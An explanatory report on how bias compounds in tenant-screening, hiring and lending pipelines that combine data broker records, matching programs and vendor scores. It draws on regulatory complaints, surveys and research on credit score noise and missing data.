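# How bias builds up when hiring, lending and rental decisions combine several purchased data and scoring services

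## How a decision is assembled from purchased data and scores

Employers, lenders and landlords often use information they buy from other companies to decide on applicants. A landlord in the United States may buy a credit report, a search of court records and a score that predicts whether the applicant will pay the rent. An enrichment service is a company that adds data, a score or a recommendation to an applicant's file to inform someone else's decision. Some are data brokers, which collect and sell information about people they have no direct relationship with. Others are scoring vendors, which turn records about a person into a number meant to predict behaviour, such as repayment. The pipeline is the sequence of data sources, models, rules and people that leads to one decision.

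Bias in a pipeline is hard to locate, partly because no single company runs all of it. A broker may hold poorer records on some groups than on others, a scoring vendor may rely on a factor that correlates with race, and a landlord may then pick a threshold that turns a modest gap in scores into a wide gap in refusals. Each company can run a component test, which checks one part of the pipeline for fairness in isolation. An end-to-end test compares the people who enter the pipeline with the final decisions about them, and few parties have the data to run one. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) argues that no single party to a hiring system could see enough to audit all of it, even if every company cooperated. That may be too strong, since full cooperation would presumably include sharing data, but it describes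 present practice well enough. A central question is whether component tests can substitute for an end-to-end test. Theorists have proved results about simplified pipelines and auditors have measured some deployed systems, but field measurements of a complete pipeline with several vendors are scarce.

### One rental application, from form to refusal

A rental application makes a good worked example because lawsuits have put details of how tenant screening works on the public record. *Digital Denials*, a National Consumer Law Center report (Wu, Nelson and Kuehnhoff, 2023), estimates that about 650 US screening companies together bring in between $1.3 billion and $3 billion a year. Many of these companies buy their public records from other reporting agencies, outside vendors or data brokers.

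Ana Torres is an invented applicant, but the practices she encounters are real. Three years ago, a former landlord filed to evict her during a dispute over repairs, and the court dismissed the case. She has an unpaid medical bill but has never missed a month's rent.

Ana types her name, date of birth, Social Security number, address, employer and income into the landlord's online form, agrees to a background check and pays a fee. The form goes to a tenant-screening company, and from then on her file will contain information she did not provide and may never see.

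The screening company sends her identifiers to a data broker and gets back the names she has used and the places she has lived. The company then uses this list mainly to decide which courts to search and which records could be hers. The landlord may see the list if the company passes on a full report.

The next step adds court records. Data brokers often scrape eviction filings from public court websites, according to the housing magazine Shelterforce (2025). A filing does not always end in a judgment against the tenant. A matching program compares Ana's name, birth date and addresses with the details in those records and attaches every case it accepts as a match. Upturn's *Response to the FTC's Request for Information on Tenant Screening* cites the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, as observing that most screening companies appear to leave the matching entirely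 to software. For Ana, the program attaches the right case, but wrong matches and outdated records also occur.

By this point a record may have passed through several companies. *Federal Trade Commission v. TransUnion Rental Screening Solutions, Inc* (2023), a complaint by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the CFPB, alleges that TransUnion's screening subsidiary bought its eviction records from LexisNexis under a contract in which it accepted all information "AS IS". According to the complaint, until June 2021 a renter who asked the subsidiary for her file learned only which jurisdiction the record came from, not that LexisNexis had supplied it, so she could not have known which company to ask for a correction at the source. A later complaint, *Green v. RentGrow, Inc* (2024), alleges a similar arrangement, in which the screening company RentGrow passes eviction data from a vendor to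 its customers.

A credit bureau (in the US, usually TransUnion, Experian or Equifax) then supplies Ana's credit score of 610, which is based on her loans, card balances, payment dates and debts in collection, including the medical bill. The plaintiffs in *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC* (2022), a class action by renters who use housing vouchers, point out that such scores predict whether a borrower will fall 90 days behind on a loan, which is a different obligation from rent. Ana's record of paying rent, the fact most relevant to her next landlord, may be missing from the file. Shelterforce notes that screening reports often leave out rent payments.

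The screening company now computes its own score. The SafeRent Score, the product at issue in *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC*, runs from 200 to 800. SafeRent discloses that it uses the bureaus' files and scores, any past evictions or bankruptcies, and the applicant's bill payment history, including accounts now past due. It does not disclose its specific sources or the weight of each factor. The plaintiffs allege that landlords receive the score and an "approve" or "deny" without the underlying credit and eviction details, and that landlords cannot change the formula. Much of the plaintiffs' description comes from the company's marketing and landlords' emails. Suppose Ana scores 478.

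Ana's landlord has set the cut-off at 500, so her application is rejected. A landlord who conditionally accepted scores from 450 to 499 would probably have let her in with a larger deposit. The cut-off is the only part of the calculation the landlord controls, and the complaint alleges that landlords set it on SafeRent's guidance, without knowing how the company calculates the scores. Ana gets a letter with the screening company's contact details. If she calls the leasing office, the staff may have little to add. One property wrote of the applicants it had turned away, "We do not know why they were denied."

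Some landlords see much more than this. *Screened Out of Housing* (2024), a survey of about 400 California landlords by the advocacy group TechEquity, found that 34% received only the underlying reports, with no score or recommendation. Another 38% received only a score or a recommendation, with no reports, and most of the rest received a mix.

*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) represents a chain of datasets and models as a directed graph. Each node is a component, and an arrow runs from one component to another that uses it. A component's parents are the components it uses directly, and its ancestors are all the components it depends on, directly or through others. The party running a component usually knows its parents, sometimes its grandparents, and seldom the whole graph. In Ana's case, the landlord's decision has one visible parent, the screening score. The company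 that sold the eviction record is two steps back, and the court, where the dismissal of her case is known, is three steps back.

### How common the services are

CDT (2023), a digital-rights group, told federal regulators that nearly 90% of landlords in a 2022 Urban Institute survey used income, job history and eviction records. The survey covered more than 1,100 landlords who do their own screening. Purchased scores and recommendations are less widespread but common. TechEquity's *Screened Out of Housing Update* (2025) added 100 landlords in Georgia and 100 in North Carolina to the California sample. Across the three states, 60% of landlords received what TechEquity calls AI-enabled reports, and 17.4% received predictions of applicants' conduct, such as whether they would break the lease or damage the property. Only 3% of roughly 2,200 tenants could name the company that had screened them.

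TechEquity cautions that the two new state samples are small. The California survey asked landlords whether they received reports, a recommendation or a risk score, but a landlord can't know whether machine learning or a fixed formula produced the score. The 60% is therefore safer as an estimate of how many landlords buy a vendor's judgement, with or without the records, than of how many use AI.

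### Hiring and lending

An employer's pipeline starts with the applicant's résumé, which a parser turns into fields such as job titles, dates and skills. An assessment game, often from a second vendor, scores the candidate's personality or ability based on how they play. A ranking model then puts the candidates in order, and a screening model, which may be the same program with a threshold added, sorts them into recommended and not recommended. In one example in Hopkins and colleagues, the chain starts earlier, with a text-recognition tool that feeds a text extractor, which feeds a model of candidate quality inside the final hiring tool. If the text-recognition tool misread the page, the error would reach the employer as part of an assessment of the candidate.

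Sharma and Molamohammadi report more than 250 commercial AI tools for human resources, but this figure does not show how many employers use them. Employers often get a high-level summary of a tool they cannot inspect, while vendors know little about how the tool performs on each employer's applicants. Some candidates do not know that software is screening them.

Lenders give the bureau score more weight because it was built to predict loan repayment. Some add alternative data, which are records outside the ordinary credit file, such as bank-account flows or utility payments. They do this especially for applicants with a thin file, which has too little history for a reliable score. A fraud check, often from another vendor, may stop an application before any credit model has assessed it. A lender can also approve a weak applicant at a higher interest rate instead of denying the loan. In a December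 2025 summary of work by the Government Accountability Office, the Senate Banking Committee (2025) warned that AI models for mortgage decisions do not provide applicants with the reasons for a denial.

The three versions share some elements. In June 2026 TurboTenant, which sells software to small landlords, announced that its screening reports would include income verification and fraud detection from another company, Snappt (*TurboTenant Partners with Snappt to Bring Industry-Leading Fraud Detection and Income Verification*, a press release carried by The US News). An applicant like Ana would then have to pass one more vendor's checks.

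### Measuring fairness

One made-up example can illustrate all the basic measures. Suppose 200 people from group A and 100 from group B apply through Ana's pipeline, which accepts 100 from A and 35 from B. Applicants count as qualified if they would pay their rent in full. Suppose 120 of the A applicants and 40 of the B applicants are qualified, and the pipeline accepts 90 of those from A and 30 of those from B.

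| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | The share of a group's applicants who pass a step or receive the favourable decision | A: 100 of 200, or 50%. B: 35 of 100, or 35% |
| Impact ratio | A group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often | 35% ÷ 50% = 0.70 for group B |
| Four-fifths rule | The US rule of thumb that an impact ratio below 0.8 signals possible discrimination | 0.70 falls short; 40 acceptances from B would just meet the mark |
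| Demographic parity | Equal selection rates across groups | Fails, at 50% against 35% |
| Equal opportunity | Equal selection rates across groups among qualified people | Holds: 90 of 120 and 30 of 40 are both 75% |
| Individual fairness | Similar people have similar chances of each outcome | Two applicants with matching incomes and payment records should have chances like 70% and 69%, and a split of 70% and 40% would fail |

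The same decisions pass one test and fail two others because, in this example, 60% of the A applicants are qualified and only 40% of the B applicants are. Which result to believe depends a good deal on where those percentages came from. A landlord never learns whether the people it refused would have paid, so someone has to estimate who was qualified, quite possibly from the same credit and court records used to calculate the score. Demographic parity avoids this problem because it ignores qualifications. Individual fairness has a different problem, since someone must first decide which applicants count as similar.

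The four-fifths rule comes from US guidelines on employee selection, but analysts also use it in other settings. They can compute a selection rate or an impact ratio either for one step or for the whole pipeline, and these results can differ.

### Three meanings of "compounding"

Writers on this subject often say that bias compounds, and they may mean any of three things.

Disparities can grow from step to step. Suppose a record check passes 90% of group A and 80% of group B, and a score cut-off then passes 90% and 80% of those who remain. Each step has an impact ratio of 0.89, above the four-fifths threshold. Over both steps, 81% of A and 64% of B get through, so the ratio falls to 0.79, just below the threshold. This can happen even if every record is accurate. A later step can also narrow the gap if it favours the group that lost more people earlier.

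One error can count several times against the same person. The FTC complaint alleges that TransUnion's subsidiary listed each event in an eviction case as a separate entry, so a renter with two cases, each with a filing and an outcome, appeared to have four. Ana's single dismissed case could take up two lines in such a report, and a score that counted lines would penalise her twice. An error can also be counted again when one score is used to calculate another. If the medical bill in her file belongs to a different Ana Torres, it lowers her bureau score and may then lower her screening score twice, through the bureau score and as a past-due account. Such errors can ruin an individual's application without creating a gap between group averages, if they fall evenly across groups.

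The third meaning concerns many decision-makers and one applicant. If three landlords each refuse 40% of applicants and decide independently, all three will refuse about 6% of the people who apply to them all (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064). If they use the same score with the same cut-off, all three will refuse 40%. Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for shared reliance on the same or similar algorithms. It can lead to "outcome homogenization", in which the same people receive the same answer from many decision-makers more often than they would if the decisions were independent. "Systemic rejection" occurs when every decision-maker refuses the same person. An end-to-end test of any one landlord's pipeline would not reveal the difference, because each landlord refuses 40% of applicants in both cases and the selection rates for each group could also be identical.

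## Errors and gaps in the records that brokers sell

A broker's file on a person can contain a record that belongs to somebody else or lack a record it should have. For example, Ana Torres's file could include another woman's eviction judgment and omit her own history of always paying rent on time.

Errors and gaps can both affect some groups more than others. People with common names are more likely to have a stranger's record mixed into theirs, while people with few accounts or unstable addresses are more likely to have gaps. This can happen even when a model doesn't use race or income. A fairness test that assumes the model's inputs are accurate and complete would miss both problems.

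### How a matching program works

Court files and rental applications rarely share an identification number, so a program has to compare the details they do share. It puts names and dates into a standard format, retrieves possible matches, often by surname, and compares each one with the applicant field by field. It accepts the records that agree closely enough under its rules. Filters may then remove some of these, and the rest go into the report.

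The FTC's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Permanent Injunction, and Other Equitable Relief* (2018) against RealPage, a large tenant-screening company, describes one such set of rules. The complaint alleges that from 2012 to 2017, RealPage's program searched for criminal records nationwide using the applicant's name and date of birth. If the landlord had also ordered a credit report, the program added any other names and birth dates it found there. Only the surname had to match exactly. A first name counted as a match if its first three letters agreed or if it sounded similar, so Anthony Jones matched Antoinette Jones when their birth dates agreed. The program also accepted court records that gave only a year of birth, so Brianna Smith, born on 15 October 1967, matched a Brittany Smith whose record gave only 1967.

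The program's filters were weak. The gender filter worked only if the application included the applicant's gender, and if the application gave no middle name, the program could report several people with different middle names. The FTC alleges that RealPage had no procedure for checking whether the results made sense, and that some reports contained photographs of different people.

RealPage disagreed with the FTC's assertions and said it settled to avoid the expense of litigating. It also pointed out that most courts leave Social Security and driver's license numbers out of their records, so every screening company has to match on weaker details. This is a fair description of the problem, but it hardly explains accepting the name Antoinette as a match for Anthony.

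### Why common names attract more errors

The expected number of false matches is the number of records in the file multiplied by the share of people who have the applicant's name and by the chance that a namesake also matches on the other details.

Suppose a file holds 100,000 records, none of them the applicant's, and a program matches records to her by full name and birth year. If 1 in 10,000 people have her name, about 10 of the records will carry it. If each namesake has a 1 in 50 chance of sharing her birth year, the expected number of false matches is 10 ÷ 50, or 0.2. For a name held by 1 in 100,000 people, the expected number is 0.02. This means 1,000 applicants with the more common names would have about 200 false matches in total, compared with about 20 for 1,000 applicants with the rarer names.

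The size of the file matters as much as the name. If the broker expands from 100,000 records to 10 million, the expected number of false matches for the common name rises from 0.2 to 20, so a matching rule that is tolerable in one county can fail badly in a national search. Requiring the full date of birth would divide every figure by about 365, but the common name would still carry ten times the risk of the rare one.

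The calculation leaves out two complications that can make the problem worse. Names go in and out of fashion, so people who share a name tend to be closer in age than people in general. And if police or landlords bring more cases against one group, names common in that group will be more common in the court file than in the general population.

Surnames are more concentrated in some ethnic groups than in others. The CFPB's advisory opinion *Fair Credit Reporting; Name-Only Matching Procedures* (2021) cites an analysis of the 2010 census in which 26 surnames covered a quarter of Hispanic respondents, compared with 319 for non-Hispanic white respondents. It also cites an estimate that the United States has more than 25,000 people with each of the names Maria Garcia, Maria Rodriguez, Maria Hernandez and Maria Martinez. In the 2020 census, according to The Washington Times (2026), 35 surnames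 covered a quarter of Hispanic people, compared with 45 for Asian people, 50 for Black people and 334 for white people. The Census Bureau's *Last Name Data From the 2020 Census* (2026) notes a change of method since 2010, so the rise from 26 to 35 may not be a real trend.

These figures measure how common a name is within a group, but court files include people from every group. Smith was still the most common surname in the country in 2010, with more than 2.4 million holders, so a white applicant named James Smith probably runs a greater risk of a false match than a Hispanic applicant with an unusual name. The CFPB inferred from the clustering of names that name-only matching was likely to produce more errors for Hispanic, Asian and Black people. The inference is sound, but it is not based on a count of false matches by group.

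Regulators have acted against loose matching several times. The CFPB lists a 2014 settlement with a company that had relied on names alone when telling employers whether applicants were on a sex offender registry. In 2015 the CFPB took action against a company that let employers leave out applicants' middle names, and in 2019 it settled with one that could match criminal records on a name plus either a birth date or an address. The CFPB's advisory opinion warned that matching on names alone broke the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the federal law on consumer reports. According to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page, the agency withdrew the opinion in May 2025, but the withdrawal did not repeal the Act's accuracy requirement.

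Stricter matching also removes true records. Under a 2015 settlement with more than thirty state attorneys general, the three national credit bureaus agreed to stricter standards for public records. From July 2017 they accepted such a record only if it came with a name, an address and either a Social Security number or a date of birth. The CFPB reports that by April 2018 they had stopped including any civil judgments or tax liens. Other reporting companies continued to include them. A landlord may therefore get the hardest-to-match records from companies that never agreed to the bureaus' standard.

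### Checking the reports against official records

The University of Maryland's *Study Shows Background Checks Don't Always Check Out* describes how Robert Stewart and Sarah Lageson measured how often private background checks are wrong. They recruited 101 people in New Jersey and obtained each person's official state report, which links arrests, charges and outcomes to fingerprints. They then ran checks on the same people through a regulated company, of the kind that serves employers and landlords, and through an unregulated provider, a category that includes "people search" websites.

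A false positive was a charge in the private report that the participant did not have. A false negative was a charge the participant had that was missing from the private report.

| Participants with at least one error | Regulated check | Unregulated check |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | 60% | 50% |
| False negative | 90% | 92% |

The regulated check did no better than the unregulated one, although with so few people the difference between 60% and 50% could well be chance. False positives and false negatives were both common in the same reports, which is more telling. Loosening a matching rule should produce more false positives and fewer false negatives, and tightening it should do the reverse. High rates of both suggest that the underlying data are poor, so adjusting the rule would not be enough.

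One participant had two drug convictions from decades earlier. He had once used an alias similar to one used by a man with a long record, so the participant's report included the other man's charges, among them attempted murder. Stewart thought this helped explain why he had always had trouble finding a decent job.

The sample was small, so the 60% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way from random variation alone. At least 90% of the participants had a charge for the private companies to miss, so nearly all must have had a criminal record, and the rates do not apply to job applicants or renters in general. The rates also count people with at least one error, and a longer record gives a company more chances to make one. The sample is too small to show much about group differences. The gap between two groups of 50, for example, would have a margin of error of about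 19 points. The study is good evidence that errors are common among people with records, but it does not show which groups are affected most.

### Eviction records with missing or wrong outcomes

An eviction record can be misleading even when it is matched to the right person. The FTC alleged that, besides duplicating entries, TransUnion's screening subsidiary reported eviction filings without mentioning that courts had dismissed the cases months or years before. In some dismissed cases, it allegedly reported a judgment for the landlord. The FTC also said the subsidiary labelled the sum a landlord had asked for as the "Judgment Amount", as if a court had awarded it, and failed to keep out records that courts had sealed. TransUnion and the subsidiary agreed to pay $15 million, including $11 million to compensate consumers.

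All of this could happen to Ana even if the program matched her to the right case. The report could omit the dismissal and list the rent her former landlord claimed during the dispute over repairs as a court-ordered debt. A scoring vendor that received this file would have no reason to doubt it.

AppFolio, another company that sells tenant reports, paid $4.25 million in 2020 to settle similar allegations. The FTC alleged that until at least April 2019 AppFolio passed on a vendor's criminal and eviction records without adequately checking them. It said some records belonged to people whose name or birth date differed from the applicant's, and others had a missing or inaccurate outcome. As with TransUnion, a vendor's mistake could reach every landlord the company served.

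These are allegations from settled cases. They show what kinds of errors occur and how those errors spread, but not what share of eviction records are wrong. Even if that share were the same for every group, some groups could have more errors per person. For example, if one filing in ten contains a mistake, a group that landlords take to court twice as often will have twice as many mistaken entries per person.

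Criminal records have similar gaps. *Do ban-the-box policies increase the hiring of applicants with criminal records?* used background checks that an employer had bought from a private service. The data had no offence dates, and the field separating misdemeanors from felonies was often empty, so the researchers judged how serious each offence was from its text description. An automated screening model using the same data might treat an old, minor offence like a recent, serious one.

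### People with too little data

Tucker (2023), in *Algorithmic exclusion*, gives a name to the problem of missing records. Algorithmic exclusion occurs when an algorithm cannot make a proper prediction about someone because it lacks data on that person. Tucker explains how it differs from ordinary algorithmic bias with a standard equation:

Y = Xβ + ε

Y is the outcome to predict, such as whether a tenant will pay. X is the facts about the individual, β is the weights the algorithm has learned from other people, and ε is whatever the prediction misses. Most research on algorithmic bias examines whether β reflects past discrimination. With exclusion, part of X is missing, which can happen even when β is fair.

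Audits tend to overlook missing data. Tucker examined one proposed framework for auditing algorithms and found that only one of its twelve components dealt with input data. That component covered whether the data were representative, not whether they were missing.

Data can be missing because nobody created them. Someone who pays in cash and has no credit card, for example, leaves few records. A broker may also fail to combine the records that do exist. To combine them, it needs a key, a detail that identifies the same person in each record. A supermarket can use a loyalty-card number, but brokers often have to rely on names, addresses, phone numbers or email addresses. An address is a poor key for the poorest households, who move often, sometimes into shelters or short-term housing. Phone numbers are also unreliable because almost 35 million are reassigned each year in the United States,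 according to Tucker. When a person's address or phone number changes, a broker may split their history between two files that each contain little information. If it adds part of that history to the file of the phone number's new owner, it leaves a gap in one person's file and a false record in the other's.

Tucker describes a test in which fourteen brokers had to predict the age and gender of people from a panel of 35,000 as they arrived at a website. The broker with the widest coverage made predictions for 14,342 of them, and eight brokers each made fewer than 600. The figures come from a study in *Frontiers* by Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield (2019), who also found that the profiles on sale were often inaccurate. But the brokers had to recognise people by browser cookies, which is much harder than looking up a named applicant.

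In a test closer to tenant screening, researchers started with names from North Carolina voter files, in which voters had stated their own race, and asked brokers to add each voter's year of birth. Tucker reports that how often the brokers failed to find a voter and how often they gave the wrong birth year both varied by race.

The broadest study, *Data Deserts and Black Boxes* (Neumann, Tucker and colleagues, 2024), ran five field tests covering 15 brokers. People with higher incomes or homes in affluent areas were more likely to have a profile, and their profiles were more likely to be accurate. Occupation, race and ethnicity, gender and household type often mattered too, though this varied by country and between online and offline data. The researchers linked successful profiling to the time people spent online and the number of devices they owned.

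In the same study, the broker's characteristics explained virtually none of the variation in accuracy, though they did help explain who had a profile. If this holds for screening data, a landlord who switches brokers might get records on more people but would be unlikely to get more accurate records on poorer applicants.

It is uncertain whether this finding holds for screening companies, because Neumann and colleagues studied profiles sold for advertising. An advertiser loses little if a broker gets someone's age wrong. Screening companies usually have a name and birth date to work from, and the law requires them to take care over accuracy, so their error rates could be quite different. The general pattern seems more likely to carry over, since any broker has less to work with when a person generates few records.

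### What later models do with a gap

How a model handles an incomplete file can matter as much as the gap itself. The designer can have the model reject the applicant, fill in an estimated value (known as imputation) or send the file to a person for review.

In a hypothetical example, a score depends only on rent-payment history, which brokers lack for 10% of applicants in group A and 30% in group B. Among applicants with complete files, 40% of each group pass. In this example, the applicants with missing histories are just as reliable as everyone else.

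| Treatment of a missing history | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject the applicant | 36% | 28% | 0.78 |
| Fill in the average history | 36% | 28% | 0.78 |
| Send to manual review | 39% | 37% | 0.95 |

Suppose 90% of group A's files and 70% of group B's are complete. If the model rejects all incomplete files and selects 40% of the complete ones in each group, it selects 36% of all applicants in group A and 28% in group B. The impact ratio is about 0.78, below the four-fifths threshold, but the model would pass a component test that used only complete files because that test would show equal selection rates.

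Imputing an average history has exactly the same effect here, because only 40% of applicants clear the cut-off and an applicant with an average history does not. If the landlord lowered the cut-off until 60% of complete files passed, everyone with an imputed history would pass too. Group B's selection rate would rise to 72%, above group A's 64%. Under either cut-off, Ana, who has never missed a payment, gets the same imputed history as someone who has missed several.

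More elaborate forms of imputation estimate the missing value from similar people, such as others in the same postcode, but the applicant is then scored partly on her neighbours' records. A model can also treat the fact that a value is missing as information. If past tenants without a recorded history fell behind more often than others, the model will give a lower score to every new applicant without one, including those whose payments nobody reported.

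For manual review, the table assumes that staff approve the same 40%, but that a quarter of the approved applicants lose the apartment while waiting. The impact ratio is much better, at 0.95. It would be worse if staff were slower or more suspicious of incomplete files, or if they asked for documents that people with unstable work or housing find hard to produce.

Gaps sometimes help the applicant, as when a broker misses a conviction and the model treats the missing record as a clean history. Tucker makes a related point that people under surveillance may prefer to be hard to predict. In screening, the people most at risk are those, like Ana, whose good history is missing while their bad history is on file.

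### Seeing and correcting the data

People could fix some of these errors and gaps if they could find out what brokers hold about them. Few can easily do so. In TechEquity's survey, hardly any tenants could even name the company that had screened them.

California has one of the strongest privacy laws in the United States. It requires data brokers to register with the state and gives residents six rights, including the rights to know what data a company collects about them and to correct it. *Privacy Without Remedy* (Gueorguieva, King and colleagues, 2026) checked the privacy policies of all 522 registered brokers and tested the request processes of a sample of 250. It estimates that 43% of brokers do not let people exercise all six rights. Only 9% had published every figure the law requires on the requests they received.

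About 92% of brokers let people ask what data they collect, and those that published figures fulfilled 73% of these requests. But few people make them. Brokers that reported a figure received a median of 10 in a year, compared with about 30,000 requests to stop selling data.

Brokers must honour requests to correct data, but Gueorguieva and colleagues point out that the law does not require them to report how many such requests they receive. The published figures therefore cannot show whether people are getting errors fixed.

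According to Gueorguieva and colleagues, 43% of brokers made people who filed requests fill in the same form several times or give the same information on separate forms. One opt-out request required eight CAPTCHA puzzles in a row. Another 37% of brokers asked for proof of identity where the law forbids it, as with requests to stop selling data. Identity checks are useful when someone asks to see a file, since without them a broker could send Ana's records to anyone using her name. A resident whose request fails generally has to complain to the state agency, because the law gives individuals only a narrow right to sue.

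The study covers brokers that chose to register, and those that did not may well behave worse. It also provides little information about the companies that assemble the final reports. Only 4% of registered brokers said they were subject to the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which gives people separate rights to dispute a report's contents and overrides some of California's rules. The findings are more relevant to upstream suppliers, where a wrong address or a mistaken link between two people may begin.

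Deleting broker records has become easier than correcting them. Since January 2026, Californians have been able to use a single request to ask every registered broker to delete their data, and brokers had to start acting on these requests in August. The request covers financial data, location data and brokers' inferences, with some exemptions. People cannot limit it to the entries that are wrong. Someone who used it to remove a stranger's debts from her file might also lose accurate records that would have helped her, and her next application could be judged on incomplete records instead of incorrect ones.

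## When one company's score becomes another company's input

Two applicants can both have a credit score of 610 even if one has fifteen years of accounts on file and the other has only a single credit card. The second score is less reliable because it is based on a thin file, but a landlord who buys only the number cannot tell. The credit bureau's thin file then becomes a problem for every company that uses the score.

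Noise is the random part of a score, unrelated to the applicant's true risk. It can average out to zero across a group and still put many individuals on the wrong side of a cut-off.

### Credit scores are less accurate for some groups

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, measured the noise in US mortgage applicants' credit scores. They linked TransUnion's 2009 to 2017 credit records on 50 million anonymised people to property deeds, marketing data and information on lenders. They checked how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, predicted who would fall behind on their debts.

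Nobody knows whether a rejected applicant would have kept up with the mortgage, so Blattner and Nelson looked at whether applicants fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan within two years. This measure is an imperfect substitute, since it identified only 35% of the approved applicants who fell behind on their mortgages. But it let the researchers include rejected applicants, and leaving them out could have distorted the comparison between groups.

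The researchers measured accuracy mainly by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen person who did not default as safer than a randomly chosen person who later defaulted. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and an AUC of 1 is perfect.

| Applicants | AUC | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| Non-minority | 0.863 | 14 in 100 |
| Minority | 0.805 | 20 in 100 |
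| Higher-income | 0.868 | 13 in 100 |
| Low-income | 0.787 | 21 in 100 |

The AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for low-income applicants, the poorest quarter of the sample. Blattner and Nelson inferred race and ethnicity from names and addresses, and the bureau estimated incomes, so some people are in the wrong group. Random mistakes like these usually make a gap look smaller than it is.

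A group's scores can be lower, less accurate, or both. In the United States, the median credit score is 743 for white people and 604 for Black people, according to *The Determinants of Credit Access in the United States*. A fixed cut-off would turn that difference into a gap in approvals even if every score were equally accurate. Noise in the scores has a separate effect on approvals.

### Why better models only partly help

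The fault could lie in the scoring model or in the data. A model may fit the majority best because most of its training examples come from the majority, or because a single formula cannot capture how both groups behave. To test these explanations, Blattner and Nelson trained their own models on about 365,000 mortgage applicants, using up to 219 items from each credit report. With their most accurate method, the AUC was 0.047 lower for minority applicants. The gap was 0.048 when they trained a separate model for each group and 0.046 when they gave the groups equal weight in training. These changes did just as little to narrow the gap between income groups.

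The contents of the files mattered much more. VantageScore's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with ten to fourteen, and minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two. The score was also less accurate for people who had defaulted before or had never had a mortgage, and both were more common in the disadvantaged groups. Together, such differences accounted for 46% of the gap by minority status and 53% of the gap by income.

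Most of the remaining gap was among people with no defaults on record. Adding data on payday loans, which ordinary credit files often lack, did not reduce it. Blattner and Nelson suggest that a first default may be harder to predict for people with unstable incomes, because it depends on shocks that can't be predicted from any credit report. Their evidence is only suggestive, but if they are right, fuller records would not close the gap completely.

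Thin credit files can also perpetuate themselves. A lender refuses an applicant because the score is too uncertain, and without the loan the applicant has no repayments to add to the file. The next lender has to rely on the same thin record.

Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, reach a different conclusion about how much a better model can do. They used Experian records on a million US households to compare a conventional credit score with a machine-learning model trained on similar information. The model had a higher AUC for everyone, with the largest gains for the groups that the conventional score served worst.

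| Group | Conventional score | Machine-learning model |
|---|---|---|
| Minority | 0.802 | 0.881 |
| Non-minority | 0.864 | 0.910 |
| Poorest fifth | 0.735 | 0.855 |
| Everyone else | 0.867 | 0.908 |

The gap by minority status fell from 0.062 to 0.029, and the gap by income from 0.132 to 0.053. Albanesi and Vamossy attribute this to the model's better handling of poor data. By their definition, 93% of the poorest fifth had thin files, compared with 39% of everyone else. They had to infer minority status from where people lived. But when they matched mortgage borrowers to records of their race, the new model ranked Black and Hispanic borrowers slightly lower, relative to other borrowers, than the conventional score did.

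The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Blattner and Nelson's best model also beat the commercial score for every group, but it narrowed the gap much less. They studied mortgage applicants, whereas Albanesi and Vamossy studied people with credit reports in general, many of whom had very little on file. A better model probably had more room to help in that broader population. Because apartment applicants resemble it more closely than they resemble mortgage applicants, scoring vendors may be able to do more for renters than the mortgage results suggest. In both studies, though, a gap remained even with the better model.

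### From noisier scores to fewer approvals

To measure how much the noise harms applicants, Blattner and Nelson built a model of a lender that combines a credit score with everything else it knows. They estimated the model partly by using the periodic exams in which US regulators check whether banks lend enough in poorer areas. Banks approve a few more loans there shortly before an exam, and the default rate on those extra loans shows how risky borderline applicants are. This helps reveal how much the lender can learn from its information.

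The standard deviation of the noise was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others. Blattner and Nelson then calculated what would happen if minority applicants' scores became as precise as everyone else's, with no change in anyone's underlying risk. The approval rate for minority applicants would rise from 37.4% to 45.4%, compared with 54.5% for others. This would cut the gap by about half, from 17.1 to 9.1 percentage points. Among rejected minority applicants, the share who were good enough risks to approve would fall from 9.7% to 6.0%.

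Equal precision is estimated to shrink the approval gap for low-income applicants only from 17.8 to 17.0 points, although the abstract says it could halve disparities for disadvantaged groups in general. Low-income applicants' scores were closer in noise to other applicants' scores, and the evidence from bank exams was weaker for them. The results also depend on the assumption that lenders know how noisy each applicant's score is and allow for it.

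A small example can show why that assumption matters. Suppose true quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in both group A and group B. The score equals true quality plus noise, which has a standard deviation of 0.5 in group A and 1.1 in group B. A lender who knows this should discount the noisier scores, so its best estimate of an applicant's quality is

estimated quality = score ÷ (1 + noise variance)

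The divisor is 1.25 for group A and 2.21 for group B. If the lender requires an estimated quality of 1, applicants need a score equal to their group's divisor. About 13% of group A and 7% of group B meet that requirement, which gives an impact ratio of 0.52.

In both groups, about 16% of people have a true quality above 1. The lender approves 64% of these people in group A but only 28% in group B, so equal opportunity fails too. A component test might still find nothing wrong, because applicants with the same estimated quality turn out equally reliable in both groups.

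The estimates for group B bunch around the average, because the lender has less reason to move anyone's estimate far from it. *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (2022) describes the same effect for job candidates. Bunching hurts a group when the cut-off is above the average and helps it when the cut-off is below.

| Lender's rule | Group A approved | Group B approved | Impact ratio |
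|---|---|---|---|
| Allows for noise, cut-off 1 | 13% | 7% | 0.52 for B |
| Allows for noise, cut-off 0 | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| Allows for noise, cut-off −1 | 87% | 93% | 0.93 for A |
| Uses raw scores, cut-off 1 | 19% | 25% | 0.74 for A |

Noise therefore does the most harm when landlords or lenders are selective. A landlord who rejects only the few riskiest applicants would accept slightly more people from the noisier group, though some of them would have serious problems that the score had missed.

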